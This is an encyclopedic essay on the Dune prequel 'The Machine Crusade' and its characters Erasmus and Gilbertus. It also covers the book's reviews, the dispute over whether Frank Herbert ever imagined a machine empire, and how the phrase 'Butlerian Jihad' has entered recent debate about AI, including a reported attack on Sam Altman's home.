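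Gilbertus escapes from Corrin after the machines' final defeat, taking Erasmus's memory core with him. *Mentats of Dune* takes place about eighty years later, when he runs a school in the marshes of the planet Lampadas. He is nearly two hundred years old, and he puts grey in his hair and roughens his skin so nobody will wonder why he looks so young. He has hidden the core at the school and draws on what Erasmus taught him, but not even his most loyal students know this.

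The Butlerians, a mass movement that hates advanced technology, are the school's most dangerous neighbours. Their leader, Manford Torondo, approves of the school because its graduates prove that people can do without computers. He doesn't know where its method came from, and would probably disapprove if he did. Gilbertus once suggested in a hypothetical classroom debate that thinking machines might not have been as terrible as people believed, and the school barely survived the reaction. Later in the novel, he refuses to make his students swear an oath to the Butlerians. They invade the school, his past comes out, and Torondo executes him.

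The people of the Old Empire got into trouble by letting machines think for them, and a Mentat learns to do that thinking himself. Ironically, Erasmus, a thinking machine, gave humanity a skill it could keep after the machines had gone, though he certainly never meant it to replace them.

But the training also carries over some of the machines' attitudes. Gilbertus teaches that the ideal Mentat should be a tool that offers projections and never takes sides. Omnius had wanted to know how to make humans useful, and would probably have found little to object to in such a person. The school is also harsh. Gilbertus chose the swamp because he believed danger would help his students concentrate. During the prince's visit, a reptile seizes a young woman from the stepping-stones and drags her under. Herbert and Anderson write that Gilbertus does not let himself show emotion, which suggests that he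 feels some. He keeps assuring his guests that the school can protect the prince's sister, who is staying there. Strictness had worked on him as a boy, and he seems never to have asked whether another approach might have worked better.

### One boy and the other captives

Erasmus's affection for Gilbertus is probably real. He can fake any expression, so displays of fondness would prove little. His secrecy about the life-extension treatment is better evidence, since he was risking the anger of the one mind that could erase him. He had also already won his bet, and had never gone to such trouble to keep any other subject alive, which makes it less likely that he only wanted to study Gilbertus for longer.

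This affection does little to protect anyone else. *The Battle of Corrin* opens more than half a century after *The Machine Crusade*, with Erasmus strolling past sealed rooms where captives strapped to beds are dying of a plague he is testing for Omnius. He is content for the plague to kill most humans, but he has doubts about it because it might kill everyone, and he wants to keep Gilbertus and have enough other people left for his research.

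Erasmus's assistant in this work is Rekur Van, the Tlulaxa slaver whose warning once brought Xavier to IV Anbus. Van fled to the machines after the League learned the truth about his people's organ trade. Erasmus cut off Van's arms and legs to make him easier to manage, and grafted them onto two laboratory assistants who had done nothing that would explain their treatment. He hopes to teach the one with four arms to juggle, because it might amuse Gilbertus. Van is hard to pity, since he enjoys reading the casualty figures. Erasmus controls him with patient rewards and punishments, much as he once trained Gilbertus, and sometimes provokes him just to see what he will do.

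Van had brought cells from Serena Butler, and Erasmus was eager to have her back. But the clone had none of her memories or passion, and he soon killed it out of disappointment. Although he dreaded losing his own memories, he had not foreseen that a clone without Serena's would not be Serena. He had more clones made, and Gilbertus grew fond of the last one.

Someone can love one person and still treat everyone else appallingly, as many human slave owners did. Erasmus's love for Gilbertus shows that he can value a human for more than data, which makes his treatment of the others harder to excuse. When he killed Manion, he could have said that he did not understand what a child meant to its mother, but by the time he tested the plague, he had raised a son and was afraid of losing him.

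## Reception and the dispute over the machine war

### Sales and reviews

*The Machine Crusade* entered the New York Times bestseller list at number seven. Publishers Weekly had forecast a bestseller, citing a $250,000 marketing campaign with extensive advertising in publications for US military personnel. The book came out six months after the invasion of Iraq. Anderson told White in *A Conversation With Kevin J. Anderson* (2003) that he found the invasion scary to watch because President Bush reminded him of the emperor in *Dune*, who trusts his bigger army and attacks the Fremen.

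Anderson also said that sales of Frank Herbert's novels had at least tripled since the first prequels appeared. Two television miniseries based on those novels came out in the same period, so the prequels were probably not the only cause of the increase.

Several reviewers found the book too long, though they disagreed about what was wrong with it. Publishers Weekly called it "bloated but occasionally brilliant" and wanted fewer battles and more of Erasmus, his human "son" and the outlaws on Arrakis. Fantasy Literature's *The Machine Crusade by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson* is harsher. Its reviewer thought the book weaker than *The Butlerian Jihad*, with shallow characters whose behaviour changes for no good reason, and complained that too much happens offstage. The reviewer at the site At Boundary's Edge, who gave the novel three out of five in 2021, found hardly any padding but still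 called it bloated, and thought the series could have been twice as long. These complaints are compatible because Herbert and Anderson fit thirteen years and many storylines into short chapters, so a reader can find the book overfull and still want more of each storyline.

Claire White wrote the warmest review, Writers Write's *The Machine Crusade (Dune series)*. She admired how the plotlines come together, found the characters vivid, and had no criticism. She also conducted the interview with Anderson, in which she is plainly a fan.

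Reviewers also split over how much of the book prepares for *Dune*. Fantasy Literature's reviewer felt that the authors were uncovering a predetermined story, and found little spark and "a lot of concrete" in it. But one Goodreads reader, writing in 2014, found the first half boring and loved the second because it sets up *Dune*. His favourite passage is a vision of the future that ends with a chant of "Muad'Dib", the Fremen name of the hero of *Dune*.

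Goodreads listed 594 reviews in October 2026, ranging from five-star reviews to one by a man who wanted to scrub the book out of his brain. One reader objected in 2019 that Erasmus is supposed to have no emotions but shows them at every step. That seems unfair, since Erasmus's attachment to Gilbertus is the point of his story, although the novel hurries through it. Another reader found the quality so uneven that he wondered whether he liked only one of the two authors. Brian Herbert says in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Brian Herbert* (2018) that Anderson tends to draft the scientific storylines and Herbert the philosophical ones, but each then rewrites the other's chapters, so the reader's suspicion is hard to test.

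Star ratings for these books warrant some caution. Before the first prequel came out in 1999, hostile fans posted about sixty one-star reviews of it on Amazon, some saying they did not need to read it. Amazon removed the reviews. Publishers' praise also warrants caution, because the description on Goodreads of a classic "in its own right" refers to the previous volume.

### What Frank Herbert wrote

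The more serious objection concerns the war itself. Early in *Dune*, an old woman of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful and secretive sisterhood, explains the Jihad to the young Paul Atreides. She says people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only allowed "other men with machines" to enslave them. In her account, the masters are humans who own the machines. Paul answers with the commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a man's mind. As quoted in *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?* (Settecase, 2024), she replies that scripture should have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind.

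In the later novel *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Herbert has Leto II, a ruler who carries his ancestors' memories, explain the Jihad more fully. Leto says its target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". He says humans had set machines to take over their sense of beauty and the selfhood from which they make judgments. He mentions no slave pens or massacres. In one of his inherited memories, a preacher tells the crowd that humans must set their own guidelines and that machines cannot do it for them. *Dune notes* reasonably asks why anyone would preach like this against an enemy that was trying to exterminate his congregation.

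Frank Herbert never defines the machine-attitude, but he describes a man who has it. The man professes to follow the Butlerian commandments but prefers "statistics to individuals" and worships routine and records. He thinks like a machine even though all his computers are human. A revolt against that habit of mind could destroy every computer and still fail. The League's war against Omnius has a much simpler aim, and critics complain that Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson replaced an unusual idea with a stock villain. *Dune notes* quotes a fan who calls the fanatical machine enemy a "hoary shopworn" cliché.

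Herbert's non-fiction supports the critics. In *Without Me You're Nothing* (1980), a guide to home computers written with Max Barnard, he mocks the prediction that computer intelligence will one day defeat human intelligence: "That makes good science fiction drama, but it ain't gonna happen." He and Barnard blame people's use of their tools and beliefs about them, and question the "power structures" that have grown up around computers. The guide appeared fifteen years after *Dune*, so it does not prove what Herbert had in mind in 1965, but it agrees closely with the old woman's speech.

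One of the weaker arguments in *Dune notes* concerns Paul's sister Alia, who also has ancestral memories. She longs for a "compliant" machine to advise her in place of a fallible human, and thinks nobody could ever distrust a machine. According to the essay, she could not think this if she remembered anything like Omnius. But Alia is losing her mind at that point in the story, and somebody who remembered disobedient machines might well wish for a compliant one.

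The essay also cites a character's remark that "mob motivation" powered the Jihad, and argues that people fighting for survival do not need their passions stirred up. In *The Machine Crusade*, however, Serena and Iblis have to work hard to keep a tired League angry, which is a fair answer to this argument. The novel preserves religious and political manipulation better than any other part of Frank Herbert's Jihad.

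### What can be said for the prequels

The best textual evidence for Brian Herbert and Anderson's version is in the glossary of *Dune*, where Frank Herbert defined the Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots" and dated it from 201 to 108 B.G. The prequels keep his starting date, since the slaves on Earth rise in 201 B.G. So conscious robots did exist in his version, and people fought to get rid of them. But he did not describe them as rulers in the definition, and people could have destroyed robots that had never governed them.

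Frank Herbert comes closer to describing machine rule in another line, which recalls that humans were once "guided by an artificial intelligence, computer brains". *Dune notes* rightly points out that "guided" would be a very mild word for what Omnius does, but the line still puts a machine in charge, which the old woman's speech does not. Herbert also wrote about killer machines. *God Emperor of Dune* contains a vision of the last humans cowering in burrows while seeking machines close in on them. *Dune notes* accepts that this means the extermination of humanity, but Herbert placed it in a possible future, not in the Jihad.

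The prequels' other defence is the Titans, who turned an empire's machines against the people who relied on them. Their conquest closely follows the old woman's speech, and critics who complain that the prequels have no human masters overlook it. But by the time of Serena's revolt, the Titans have long served Omnius. The prequels keep the first half of Frank Herbert's story in the right order, but the critics are right that the reason for the Jihad has changed.

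*The Dune Encyclopedia* (1984), which the English professor Willis McNelly compiled in Frank Herbert's lifetime, offers a third version. Its heroine, the priestess Jehanne Butler, loses her unborn daughter in hospital. She discovers that the hospital's director, a self-programming computer, has been ordering abortions without medical grounds, and the revolt grows from there. Serena Butler has the same surname and also loses a child to a machine, so Brian Herbert and Anderson may have borrowed from this account. But Erasmus belongs to an empire that captured Serena in war, while people put a computer in charge of Jehanne's hospital because they thought it sensible, which is much closer to people handing over their thinking.

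McNelly later said, in a statement reproduced in *Dune notes*, that he and Frank Herbert had planned to write a prequel together along these general lines. He said Herbert had approved the outline and a finished first chapter but died before they could continue. According to McNelly, they had often discussed the project by telephone, but he admitted that he had nothing in writing from Herbert.

### The notes

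Brian Herbert and Anderson also appeal to private evidence. They say that in 1997 they found a large quantity of Frank Herbert's working notes, as well as material for a seventh novel, "Dune 7", in safe deposit boxes. A thread on a hostile fan forum, *The Alleged "Dune 7 Notes"*, collects their descriptions of these papers from 1999 to 2009, which vary considerably. They gave the length of the working notes as 1,300 pages in some interviews and 3,000 in others. Anderson repeatedly called the Dune 7 outline "full and complete". In 2006 Brian Herbert said it was perhaps two and a half pages long and offered clues more than a roadmap, but in 2009 he called it a 30-page outline.

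Ordinary carelessness would explain most of this, though the fans treat it as proof of a hoax. A short outline could sit among 30 pages of notes, which fits what Brian Herbert told Science Fiction Book Club in 2018, and people misremember how many sheets were in a box. The papers very probably exist. Frank Herbert's grandson Byron Merritt said in 2004 that he had seen them, although as a family member he is not a neutral witness.

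The notes' content on the Jihad matters more for *The Machine Crusade* than the size of the Dune 7 outline, and the authors have claimed less about that content than their critics suppose. In 1999 Anderson mentioned "some back-history". In 2002 he said that the notes gave them a broad outline of the great events behind the *Dune* universe "but none of the details". Merritt said in 2003 that his grandfather had only hinted at this period, which left the authors plenty of room. In 2004 he said that the basic history came straight from the notes. Both statements could be true if the notes record little more than that humans overthrew the machines.

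The two sides disagree about whether Frank Herbert ever planned a machine empire. One page in his handwriting that mentions something like Omnius would do much to settle the question, but the authors have not produced one. In 2004 they told a Russian fan site that publishing the notes would give away the story. This was a fair excuse only until 2007, when the second of their two novels based on Dune 7 came out. Until someone publishes the notes, the sensible course is to judge the prequels against the six novels Frank Herbert finished and to treat Omnius as his successors' invention.

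### The authors on artificial intelligence

White asked Anderson in October 2003 whether he thought AI was dangerous. Anderson replied that computers were not going to take over. He said it had been realistic in the 1960s to fear that they would enslave people, but nobody still worried that their Apple Macintosh would take over the world. He expected people to merge with computers. People already carried Palm Pilots, a type of pocket organiser, and he thought they would soon want the same thing inside their heads. He did not expect giant robots with bullwhips, because "what would a robot want a human to do anyway?"

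This is a surprising view from Anderson, who had just co-written a novel in which robots keep humans in pens. He also could not imagine a society outlawing such technology unless a fanatical religious crisis forced it to, which is more or less what happens in his trilogy. He seems to have regarded the machine war as an adventure story, not a forecast. His own forecast was partly right. By 2026 many people did worry about computers taking over, but not about personal computers like the Macintosh.

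Brian Herbert took the warning more seriously. When Science Fiction Book Club asked him in 2018 what message his father had meant *Dune* to convey, he listed distrust of political leaders, care for the environment and "beware of thinking machines". A reader asked about a theory that the *Terminator* films, in which a computer network tries to wipe out humanity, derive from the Butlerian Jihad. Herbert said he had noticed the resemblance himself, and that *Dune* came first. Anderson had told White much the same about James Cameron, who directed the early films.

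Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson apparently read Frank Herbert's few lines as the outline of a robot war. If so, they did not knowingly replace his idea with a more commercial one, as some fans suspect they did, because they thought the robot war was his idea. Frank Herbert's 1980 computer guide suggests that he would have disagreed.

### "Butlerian Jihad" in the AI debate

Most people who now bring up the Jihad in arguments about AI draw on Frank Herbert. Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* says that reliance on AI had produced a ruling class of technocrats, whom people feared more than their programs, and that the cause was not robots trying to eradicate humans. The article adds that Herbert probably did not mean this as a warning and mainly wanted to keep computers out of the story so that he could write about power and society. Settecase, who thinks it may be time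 to shun generative AI, starts from the old woman's conversation with Paul.

In November 2026, Leanpub (2026) announced *Other Men With Machines*, a book by Ian Johnson about the power structure around AI. According to the announcement, almost nobody finishes the sentence the title comes from, but Popular Science and Settecase both quote it to the end.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'*, writes that AI "doomers", who expect the technology to end in catastrophe, borrowed their script from Frank Herbert's classic. Herbert is an odd source to credit if the catastrophe is a machine that kills everyone, because that is closer to the prequels' Omnius than to anything he wrote about the Jihad. The likeness doesn't show that anyone took the idea from the prequels, though, since murderous computers were common in fiction long before 2002.

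In April 2026, prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, with attempted murder, accusing him of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Dee reported in *Fighting technology is futile* (The Spectator, 2026) that Moreno-Gama had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord and Instagram. The podcast makers at Longview Investigations, who had interviewed him in January, gave his username on another Discord server as "Butlerian Jihad" and said he was apparently a *Dune* fan. His public defender has suggested that he was in an acute mental health crisis. On 8 July, a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

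Nothing that Dee or Longview Investigations reported connects Moreno-Gama with *The Machine Crusade*, and a username is weak evidence of what somebody has read. Dee describes fears of superintelligence and human extinction in his posts. A much more obvious source for these is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a non-fiction book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that Moreno-Gama recommended to his followers. The book calls for political action, and Dee notes that he ignored its calls for nonviolence. His posts also attacked AI executives as psychopaths who were gambling with other people's lives, which sounds more like a complaint about "other men with machines".

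The attack made the phrase better known. In *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, McBryde (2026) says he had predicted that it would become political vocabulary and winced when he read about the username. A few weeks later, he found social media users declaring that Pope Leo XIV had launched the Jihad with his encyclical on AI. Denis Villeneuve's *Dune* films have probably helped as well. Villar (2026) wrote his newspaper column, *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and the future of AI*, after the studio released a teaser for the third film.

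How a writer explains the name "Butlerian Jihad" is a rough clue to which version of the war he or she knows. In the prequels, the name comes from Serena Butler. Dee mentions neither Serena nor the prequels. She traces the name to Samuel Butler, whose novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that outlawed machines because a philosopher argued that they would surpass their makers.

The prequels' version of the war has had its clearest success on television. *Dune: Prophecy* (2024), a series that draws on Brian Herbert and Anderson's later novel *Sisterhood of Dune*, opens with a narrator recalling humanity's war against the thinking machines. She says that an Atreides led the resistance and that history accuses a Harkonnen of deserting the fight. These are Vorian Atreides and Abulurd Harkonnen, the grandson who took back Xavier's disgraced name. An appendix to *Dune* already mentions that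 an Abulurd Harkonnen was banished for cowardice after the Battle of Corrin, but Brian Herbert and Anderson made that battle the last one against the machines.
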